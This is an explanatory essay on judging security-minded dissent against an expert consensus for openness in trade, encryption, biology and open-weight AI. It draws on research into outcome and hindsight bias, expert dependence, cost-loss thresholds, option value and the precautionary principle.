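# Judging security-minded dissent from a consensus for openness before the outcome is known

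## What does it mean to judge a warning before the outcome is known?

Disputes over openness arise when a government, an industry or a scientific field has to decide whether goods, technology or knowledge should move freely. Most of the experts involved may favour free movement because it brings income and discovery, while a minority warns that it will also help a hostile state, a criminal or a careless user do harm. Such disputes have gone on for decades over trade with China, encryption and the publication of biological research, and in 2026 they also concern artificial intelligence (AI). The people in charge have to judge the warning before anyone knows the outcome, because waiting to find out means choosing openness in the meantime.

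In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. In the foreword, they cite the telecoms makers Huawei and ZTE and the drone maker DJI, and conclude, "In each case, the warning came early. The response came far too late." That may be true of all three companies and still be little help to an official judging a new warning. The chairmen picked their cases knowing how Washington had eventually responded. To learn from such a list, the official would also need the warnings that Washington ignored without harm, and a way to tell the two groups apart using only what people could see at the time.

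### Consensus, dissent and whom one counts

An *openness consensus* is the prevailing view in a named community, at a named time, that trade, technology or knowledge should flow more freely. *Security-minded dissent* is a minority view that someone should restrict that flow because it would help an adversary, a criminal or a careless actor do harm. Naming the community matters because the same person can be in the minority in one community and in charge of another.

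Who counts as a dissenter depends on which group's views are counted, and key escrow is a clear case. In key escrow, a third party keeps copies of encryption keys so that officials with legal authority can read messages. Under the US government's Clipper plan of April 1993, the Commerce Department and the Treasury would each hold one part of every telephone chip's secret key, and police with a court order could obtain both parts and decrypt a tapped call, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The officials who wanted this access held state power but were a minority among cryptographers, so they would count as dissenters at a cryptography conference but not within the executive branch.

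The same difficulty arises with AI. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that users can remove the safeguards of such a model more easily than those of a closed one, and that the developer cannot recall the weights after release. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to build the capacity to monitor them and to act later. Firms also disagree. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. So a person who wanted restrictions in 2024 dissented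 from the agency but had some company among the leading developers, though only some, because a firm can keep its own models closed without asking the state to close other people's.

A similar problem arises in biology with dual-use research, which has legitimate aims but yields results that someone could also use to cause harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help vaccine makers, but it may also help a weapons programme. Most researchers who do such work may favour openness when most biosecurity officials do not. Anyone who says that "most experts" favoured openness should therefore specify which community of experts they mean and when it held that view.

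### Three claims inside one warning

Whoever makes it, a warning of this kind bundles together three claims:

- The threat claim: the threat is real. Some adversary, criminal or careless actor could do the harm and plausibly would.
- The openness claim: openness makes the threat materially worse than it would otherwise be.
- The remedy claim: the proposed restriction would reduce the harm at a tolerable cost.

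The threat claim and the openness claim need separate judgments, though people on both sides tend to argue as though one settled the other. Suppose that a hostile state does want a certain machine tool, but can buy one nearly as good from a third country. Then the threat claim is true even though the openness claim is mostly false. The openness claim depends on *marginal risk*, the harm that openness adds beyond what people could already do by other available means. Marginal risk is hard to estimate even in principle, because the estimate compares the world with one that nobody observes. Bengio and colleagues add that successive AI releases may each carry an acceptable marginal risk and still add up to a large increase in total risk. A dissenter who is wrong about a single release may therefore still have a valid concern about the series.

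The remedy claim can be false even when the other two are true. The National Research Council noted that private buyers did not have to use Clipper, so a person could accept that encryption would help criminals and still doubt that this scheme would catch many of them. The $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, which the House Homeland Security Committee chairmen cite, is evidence of how much it costs to reverse a choice late. It does not by itself establish that anyone had used the equipment to do harm, or that an earlier ban would have been cheap.

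Splitting the warning into separate claims also makes it easier to estimate the chance that the whole warning is right. Suppose a forecaster puts the threat claim at 80%, the openness claim at 50% if the threat is real, and the remedy claim at 50% if both of the others hold. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the stakes, but it is far below the 80% that the forecaster would give if asked only whether the danger was real.

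It also matters which claim is false. If the threat claim is false, there is no reason to restrict anything. If only the remedy claim is false, that particular restriction is unjustified, but the warning still holds and the sensible response is to look for a better measure. Critics who show that a ban would not work sometimes write as if they had also ruled out the threat, and dissenters who show that the threat is real sometimes write as if that were enough to justify the ban.

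### Four combinations of decision and outcome

Once the authorities have chosen, and time has passed, a dispute ends up in one of four places.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| They restrict | The restriction was too weak or too late, or the harm came by another route | The restriction worked, or there was little to prevent |
| They stay open | The dissenters look right, though the harm might have come anyway | The dissenters look wrong, though luck or other defences may be the reason |

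Each combination of policy and outcome has more than one possible explanation. The hardest to interpret is a restriction followed by no harm, because a restriction that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Supporters will credit the restriction, opponents will say the threat was imaginary, and the outcome alone is consistent with both. Harm after openness is strong evidence that the threat was real, but weaker evidence that openness was to blame, since the adversary might have succeeded without it.

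Two further terms therefore describe the decision, not its outcome. *Warranted caution* is a restriction that the evidence and the stakes justified at the time. *Overreaction* is a restriction whose expected drawbacks outweighed the harm it could then be expected to prevent. Harm may or may not follow in either case. Both definitions assume that people have to decide before they have good evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, while delay may allow serious harm.

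### Why a good decision can end badly

Decision analysts consider it elementary to separate a decision from its outcome. Ward Edwards, one such analyst, wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet", and one judges a bet by its stakes and odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether other people judge decisions this way. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain and keeps him from work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If 70 is the figure for those who survive, the operation offers an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 further years with less pain, against 10 without it. It is a reasonable bet despite the risk of death.

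Twenty students rated this and similar medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They gave the physician's choice to operate an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, success raised ratings by 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they still rated decisions higher when the outcome was a success.

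Readers of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew something more, so another of the five experiments used simple gambles, with choices rated from 30 to −30. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 received an average rating of 7.5 when the gambler won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome also affected ratings of the cautious choice. Taking the certain $200 was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. A restriction resembles the cautious choice, except that nobody sees how the gamble would have turned out.

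In the last experiment, the bias worked against good judgement. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student choose card decks for them. In one version, the fellow student tried a deck of unknown composition, lost, sensibly switched to an ordinary deck, and lost again. In another, the student won with the unknown deck, switched away from it for no good reason, and won again. After the losses, 12 participants became less willing to let the student choose and 3 became more willing. After the wins, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

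Twenty students is a small sample, but a larger study found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online and showed each of them only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was smaller among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, at 1.71 against 0.96.

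### Why past warnings look clearer than they were

Outcome bias appears even when everyone knows that the risk was 8%. In political disputes nobody knows the risk, and judgments are also subject to hindsight bias, in which people who have learned the outcome misjudge how likely it was beforehand. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing the ending. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that reported one of the outcomes as fact. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four endings were false. In one run, the uninformed group put the probability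 of a British victory at 33.8%, while the group told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events and groups. In every one, people who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The increase was larger for outcomes that the uninformed group had considered less likely.

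Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated the relevance of this detail on a seven-point scale. Those told of a British victory gave it 5.78, those told of a Gurkha victory 4.11, and those told no outcome 4.28. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, had made the same observation about the American failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor, that signals which look plain after a disaster were ambiguous before it. An old warning about Huawei benefits in the same way when read in 2026, because the reader's attention goes to the sentences that came true.

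Trying to ignore a known outcome did not help much. In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and then tried to answer as they would have without it, but their answers were still inflated by an average of 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew an outcome overestimated the others' foresight by 8.7 points. An investigating committee does much the same thing when it asks what officials should have seen.

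The size of the effect is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The other failure may not be independent of theirs, since it also extends the experiment to depressive symptoms and reports its null result in almost the same sentence. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), points to a wide variety of experiments and real settings in which others have found the bias. It seems fair to expect the bias in any review of past warnings without estimating its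 size.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey allow them two legitimate uses. In a run of similar decisions, each result teaches something about the odds of the next. And when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, a good or bad result hints at the quality of that hidden knowledge. Security warnings often fit the second case. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the House chairmen drew partly on classified briefings. Their report also has a classified annex. Outsiders therefore have some reason to think better of the secret evidence behind a warning if the warning comes true, and worse of it if the warning fails.

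For everything else the judge needs records from before the event, because memory is a poor substitute. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the probabilities of possible events there. When asked to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had taken place. According to Fischhoff's retrospective, simply telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

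## How much is a consensus for openness worth as evidence?

An official who has to judge a warning in advance can rarely check it personally. Trade economists may call a deal safe while an intelligence analyst expects it to help a rival army, and the official has neither the training nor the data to settle the matter. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. It is the problem of whether a layperson who remains a layperson can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

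- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### What secrecy does to each kind of evidence

Most steps in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still follow the debate, and if one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Classified evidence weakens this inference, because outsiders cannot tell whether a security official who leaves an objection unanswered in public has no answer or has one in a secret file. Giving the decision-maker access to the file solves only part of the problem, because most of the people who could find its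 weak points still cannot read it.

Secrecy also divides the experts into outsiders, who may agree with one another only because none of them has seen the secret evidence, and insiders, who may agree because they have all read the same file.

Appraisals by qualified judges are somewhat better evidence. A panel of outside scientists with security clearance can read the file and report whether it supports the warning. Credentials are also public, but they cover only the field in which a person earned them. An economist who can judge what a restriction would cost may be a poor judge of what a foreign army could do with a machine tool. So a consensus of economists is evidence mainly about the remedy claim, and much less about whether the threat is real.

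Interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover, since employers and budgets are usually public even when the evidence is not. They can also matter a good deal. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Part of that gap may arise because companies choose to study their more promising drugs, but a reader who knew only the sponsor could still better predict a study's conclusion.

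Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because time can turn an esoteric statement into one that anybody can check. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Security warnings can seldom be tested so clearly. The harm may take decades to appear, a restriction may prevent it, and an agency may keep both its successes and its failures secret. Herrmann (2022) shows in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice* that a novice can do nearly as well as the best expert available by weighting experts according to past accuracy, but only on repeated questions whose answers the novice eventually sees.

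### Ten experts and two sources

When the arguments are secret and the experts have little track record, officials tend to fall back on counting how many experts hold each view. How much that count is worth as evidence depends on how the experts came to agree.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to call a technology safe when it is safe as when it is not. The expert's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If ten such experts independently call the technology safe, the ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. An official who started at even odds would then put the chance that the technology is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

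Now suppose that all ten took their view from two consultants' reports, each with a ratio of 3, and added nothing of their own. The headcount is still ten, but the combined ratio is 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, and the chance that the technology is unsafe is 1 in 10.

Independence in this calculation has a particular meaning. Good experts should often agree, because they are all responding to the same facts. They are *conditionally independent* if, once it is fixed whether the technology is safe, one expert's view gives no further clue to another's. Goldman sets out the arithmetic for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. Their joint ratio is

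P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. Someone who follows X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if the figure is 40% whether X is right or wrong. Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This could happen if Y ran a separate experiment, or checked X's reasons for flaws and found none.

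Experts can fail this test even if they have never met. In an example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, one woman tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people use the strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the woman calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, an onlooker should put the odds at even, because each side offers the result of one method. Likewise, a hundred economists who run the same trade model offer only one result. Barnett's general rule is that agreement adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty. *Value of independence between experts* makes a related argument for variety, that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept errors.

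Most real experts fall somewhere between copying each other and full independence. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) works out what a listener who starts at even odds should believe after hearing two equally good experts' probabilities for a claim. If both say 70% and have exactly the same evidence, the listener should say 70%. If their evidence is conditionally independent, the listener should say 84% (0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²)). If they share about half their evidence, Weatherson's approximation gives 77%.

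Adding more experts does not solve the problem. Gaba writes in *Question the Consensus of Experts* that ten similar experts may supply only as much information as two or three independent ones, and cites an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. If forecasters' errors were that correlated, the standard formula for the variance of an average implies that ten forecasts would be about as precise as 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand would be about as precise as 1.7.

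### How agreement spreads without evidence

Decisions can come to depend on one another even when everyone behaves sensibly, as in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose regulators in ten countries decide one after another whether to approve a foreign firm's network equipment. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, and sees the earlier decisions but not the earlier test results. A regulator whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own test.

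The first two tests are clean, and both regulators approve. The third regulator's test finds a fault, but she infers that the first two were clean, weighs two good results against one bad one, and approves. The fourth knows that she would have approved whatever her test showed, so he also weighs the two clean results against his own and approves. The rest do the same. Unanimous approval by ten regulators is therefore worth only 4 to 1 (2 × 2) as evidence that the equipment is safe. Starting from even odds, that leaves a 20% chance that it is unsafe. The public record would look the same if all eight later tests had found a fault. If the regulators had published their test results along with their decisions, the cascade could not have lasted.

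Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* gives a similar example from science. In the early twentieth century, the physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. Other French physicists then reported seeing them too, presumably because of Blondlot's standing, and the theory won wide acceptance in France.

### What followers and dissenters add

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster whom several sensible people follow. The followers may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology. When they repeat the forecast, a newcomer learns that people who know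 the forecaster's record trust the forecast, which is a reason to trust it more.

Coady seems right about this, but there is a limit to how much such followers can add. Suppose a newcomer thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good, with 90% accuracy, or useless, with 50%. A forecast of rain heard alone then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.3 to 1. If the followers convince the newcomer that the forecaster is good, the ratio rises to 9 to 1, and more followers cannot raise it further. Goldman could also reply that people who choose their forecaster carefully are not blind followers, since they are more likely to be following someone who is right. On either reading, ten ministries that endorse one trusted laboratory's safety finding give a reason to trust the laboratory, but their endorsements do not count as ten separate findings.

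Dellsén argues that a large majority with a few dissenters is often more convincing than unanimous agreement. In an illustrative example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and sees a 1% chance that nearly all the others went along with the majority. Otherwise, each of the remaining 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. On these assumptions, the theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it and 5 do not. Unanimous agreement supports it noticeably less, about as much as a split of 86 to 14.

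This is because independent experts make mistakes. If each has a 90% chance of accepting a true theory, the chance that all 49 accept it is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. Conformity is much more likely to produce unanimity, so even a 1% initial suspicion of conformity is enough to make unanimity look like a sign of it. Dellsén's result depends on the layperson's starting assumptions and does not apply where experts could hardly be wrong, such as on the rough shape of the Earth.

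In disputes over openness, the argument weakens the dissenters' case as well as the consensus. A few objectors within a field are a sign that its members are free to disagree, which makes the majority more credible. Their existence does not prove that the question is wide open. Dissent is only a sign of this freedom if the dissenters could have agreed with the majority. If an agency would have objected to a release whatever the field thought, its objection is not evidence of whether the scientists who approved it were thinking for themselves.

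### The same tests for dissenters

People who warn against openness have interests too, and they can copy one another as easily as the majority can. If three agencies issue warnings that all rest on one informant, an official should count them as one.

Suppose an agency stands to gain powers or money from a restriction, and would warn of danger 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. An engineer with nothing to gain, who would warn in 60% of real cases and 10% of false ones, gives a ratio of 6. The agency is more informative when it speaks against its interest, because if it says there is no danger, the ratio is 40% to 10%, or 4 to 1 in favour of safety. Exporters' claims that a trade deal is safe deserve the same skepticism as the agency's warnings, and an exporter's request for limits on its own sales deserves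 more attention than either.

The discount applies to what interested parties assert, and much less to evidence that others can check. A steelmaker that wants protection from imports may call them a threat to national security because that argument is the most likely to succeed. But if it produces a shipping record showing its foreign rival supplying a weapons plant, the record could be accurate despite the steelmaker's motive, so an official should verify it and look for what the steelmaker left out.

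Interests can also affect a whole field, which is harder for outsiders to see. Goldman notes that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. That could be true of biologists who want to publish and of biosecurity researchers whose grants depend on the threat. People also choose their fields, so those who go into open science probably already valued openness, and those who become threat analysts were probably already more worried than average.

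Selection is also a problem when a committee or newspaper looks for alarmed experts. Suppose that 100 competent analysts study a harmless technology, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. On average, five will make this mistake, and there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. A committee can therefore learn very little from three worried witnesses at a hearing unless it also knows how many analysts studied the technology and were not worried. If 50 of the 100 were alarmed, that would be much stronger evidence of danger.

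### Can a novice apply these tests?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's five kinds of evidence do not help when people most need them. Polished debaters can seem to win arguments without being right. In the dispute over climate change, both sides can point to impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of being swayed by money. Counting experts helps only if they are sufficiently independent, but scientists have to rely on one another for most of what they know, and judging when they do so too much takes knowledge of the field. In Levy's view, people use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the experts they employ, while someone who distrusts universities will apply the same criteria and reach a different conclusion. Levy adds that disputes the criteria settle easily tend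 not to last.

In the example of the ten experts, an official who wants to know whether the ratio is nearer 59,049 or 9 has to find out where the ten opinions came from. The official needs no special expertise to ask each expert what they read, whether they ran their own test, and when they made up their mind. But the official would need expertise to tell whether an economist who read one of the two reports checked it well enough to add anything. So Levy is right that a novice cannot put an exact figure on what the consensus is worth, but a novice can often show that the headcount overstates it.

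If a government would make the same decision at odds of 9 to 1 as at 59,049 to 1, it does not need to know which figure is right. If the decision would differ, the government, unlike Levy's ordinary citizen, can pay for a new test by people who have not seen the two reports. That test would be better evidence than an eleventh opinion based on those reports.

Levy's objection is hardest to answer when the evidence is secret, because the official cannot question the original sources and has to trust someone who can. Levy would put the effort into institutions whose endorsement is a better guide to reliability. A review panel with security clearance could be one, if it included people who favour openness and were free to publish its conclusion. If the agency that issued the warning also picked the panel, the official would learn little from the panel's approval beyond what the agency had already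 said.

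## When is it worth acting on a warning that is probably wrong?

After an official has discounted a warning for shared sources and for the interests of the people who gave it, the remaining probability that it is right may be small. A government may still sensibly pay to prevent the harm, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. The official needs to know how small the probability can get before prevention is no longer worth the cost.

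### The action threshold

Weather forecasters answer this question with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to the early twentieth century. Suppose a council can pay C to grit its roads, and ice on untreated roads would cost it L. If the chance of ice is p, leaving the roads alone costs p × L on average, so the council should grit when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L. Richardson cites estimates of this ratio of 0.125 for road gritting and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners. An orchard owner at the lower end should therefore protect the crop even if the warning has a 97% chance of being wrong. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies the same rule to a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane, where someone has to put a number on human suffering to estimate L.

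Grit, in this simple version, prevents all the damage. Restrictions on trade or publication rarely do, so Richardson's more general version divides the cost by only the part of the loss that the action can prevent. For a dispute over openness, let p be the chance of harm if the flow stays open, L the size of that harm, e the share of it that a restriction would prevent, and C the cost of the restriction, including lost income and discoveries that come late or never. Restricting has the better expected result if

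p × e × L > C

The *action threshold* is the probability at which the two sides are equal, C / (e × L).

Suppose that C is 20 and L is 1,000, measured in the same unit. If the restriction would prevent half of the harm, the threshold is 20 / 500, or 4%. If the adversary can buy nearly the same item elsewhere, the restriction might prevent only a twentieth of the harm, and the threshold rises to 20 / 50, or 40%. If it would prevent only 2% of the harm (e = 0.02), the threshold reaches 100%, and no evidence about the adversary's intentions would justify the restriction. Marginal risk therefore matters as much as the size of the threat. If a dissenter proves that the harm would be ten times larger than people thought, but the restriction would prevent only a tenth of the share they expected, the threshold does not change.

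The same inequality separates warranted caution from overreaction, provided that the numbers are the ones people could reasonably have used at the time. It also explains why a sound policy can have an embarrassing record. Imagine 20 unrelated warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, in a field where the threshold is 4%. Restricting all 20 flows costs 400. On average one of the threats is real, and the restriction saves 500 of the 1,000 it would have cost. The government comes out 100 ahead, though a critic could look back at 19 restrictions that prevented nothing and be right about every one. (How often real precautions have proved needless is a historical question, which the arithmetic cannot answer.)

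The formula treats a certain loss of 20 as equal to a 2% chance of losing 1,000. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% risk of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses only $19.80 on average. Richardson shows that this kind of risk aversion lowers the threshold for acting on a warning.

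When a harm is rare and large, wanting to avoid extreme losses can considerably lower the probability at which a warning is worth acting on. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) models a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in 30 on average, with protection costing a tenth of the loss. A forecaster who wanted the lowest average loss would give false alarms on about 8% of the uneventful days, compared with 23% for one who wanted to limit the damage in exceptionally bad months. Governments usually care more about avoiding ruin than about saving a little each year, so this result gives some support to cautious officials. But Stephenson assumes many independent events of the same kind, and a government may face only a handful of comparable decisions about technology in a generation.

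Repeated false alarms also make users lose trust, which an analysis of a single decision misses. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty for this. Similarly, if a security agency's last three warnings came to nothing, firms may ignore the fourth, so C should include part of that future loss.

### What waiting is worth

So far the official has had to choose once and for all, but officials can often wait and learn more. The value of keeping a choice open in the meantime is called *option value*, an idea that comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will generally justify some restriction of it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*,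 considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average before deciding will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning with a two-period model. A government can develop a piece of land now or leave it until the second period, when it will know what the land is worth undeveloped. Development can't be reversed, so the government keeps both options only if it waits.

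A decision to release a technology can have the same structure. Suppose releasing it brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is also a 5% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case releasing it in either period causes a single loss of 300.

| | Harmless (95%) | Dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −280 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release if harmless | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
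| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 10 | −290 | −5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5, so an official choosing only between release and prohibition would release. Waiting one period to learn whether the warning is right gives up a benefit of 10 but avoids the loss entirely, so it is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the official learns nothing by waiting, the risk is still 5% but only one period of benefit remains. It is then best never to release, so waiting is worth 0.

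*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, measures option value against the best choice that does not involve waiting. Here that gives 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Fisher compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, which gives 9.5. Both values fall to zero when there is nothing to learn.

The chance to learn also lowers the probability of danger at which the official should act. If the only alternative to release were a permanent ban, the official should hold the technology back when the chance of danger exceeded 20 / 300, or 6.7%. If waiting one period would reveal the truth, waiting is better than releasing immediately whenever that chance is above 3.4%. So at 5%, a dissenter would be right to ask for a delay but wrong to ask for a ban, even with the same evidence and the same beliefs about the threat.

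However, waiting for the study is worthwhile only if it is good enough at detecting danger. If it caught only half of dangerous technologies and never flagged a harmless one, waiting for it and releasing after a clean result would be worth 2.25, less than releasing at once. The study would need to catch at least 69% of dangerous technologies for waiting to be the better choice. Anyone who asks for a delay should therefore be able to describe the study they want and say which result would lead them to drop their objection.

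It is less clear how large option value is in practice. According to the OECD chapter, one study of forests in Costa Rica found that it justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey was small and its questions were hypothetical, and neither study concerned security.

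### Irreversibility on both sides

Nobody can take back a published method or a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and dissenters often base their argument on this. But restrictions can be hard to reverse too. A licensing office acquires staff whose jobs depend on it, and the domestic firms it shelters from competition will lobby to keep it. Foreign customers who cannot buy may switch permanently to a rival supplier.

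In the two-period example, waiting is worth 9.5 only if the release goes ahead promptly once the study finds it harmless. If there is only an even chance of that, because officials may keep the restriction anyway or a competitor may have taken the market, waiting is worth 4.75, slightly less than the 5 from releasing immediately. A restriction that expires on a fixed date unless somebody renews it keeps more of its option value than one that stays until somebody repeals it.

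Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes the same tension in pollution policy. If damage is permanent, a government has reason to act early, because it can relax its rules after good news but cannot undo the damage after bad news. If the cost of control is permanent, it has reason to wait, because it cannot recover the money if good news shows that the controls were unnecessary. In several of the climate models Pindyck reviews, the second effect is larger. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, also says it is often larger and lists political inflexibility among its causes. Models that include a possible catastrophe can favour acting early instead, and Pindyck concluded that research had not settled the matter.

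These results may not carry over to technology. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a government that delays for a year adds only a year's emissions. Exports of goods are somewhat similar, since a government that allows them now can still stop later shipments. But a buyer may learn enough from the first few to make copies. A scientific result becomes fully available on the day it is published. All else equal, the case for pausing is therefore stronger for publication than for trade.

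### The precautionary principle

Those who favour acting on uncertain threats often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein regards this as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof before acting. The weak form is also consistent with the action threshold, since a threshold of 4% is far below certainty.

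In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the Wingspread Declaration, a stronger form of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein reads the strong form as demanding strict controls on anything that might plausibly harm people or nature, however thin the evidence or expensive the controls.

Sunstein objects that this version "leads in no direction at all", because there are risks on every side. Slow approval of new medicines protects some patients from harmful drugs, but others die waiting for drugs that would have saved them. Banning nuclear power may mean burning more coal. In each case the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein argues that people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks, and because they give more weight to losing what they have than to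 missing out on gains.

The same problem arises in security disputes. Selling an advanced machine to a rival might strengthen its army, but refusing might push the rival to build its own industry and deprive the seller of income that would have paid for the next model. Both are possible risks to national security, so an official who consistently followed the strong form could neither sell nor refuse.

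Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form is a rule about who has to provide the evidence. It gives firms a reason to research the risks of their own products. On this reading the principle does not paralyse anybody, because it sets a default and a way out of it. That seems a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but it does not reduce what is lost by following the default. The argument for putting the burden on firms is also strongest when firms know most about the danger. If the main evidence is in an intelligence agency's secret files, firms cannot examine it or rebut it.

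Other philosophers have tried to limit when the precautionary principle applies. Hopster defends it as a decision rule for when cost-benefit analysis fails, and notes that scholars generally agree the threat must be a realistic possibility. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" principle, which *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects because several different practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than any one rule. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a narrower, more practical principle, under which governments would pay a premium to freeze the status quo while they gather information about irreversible harm. In a two-period example, the premium is the first period's benefit of 10, which is given up.

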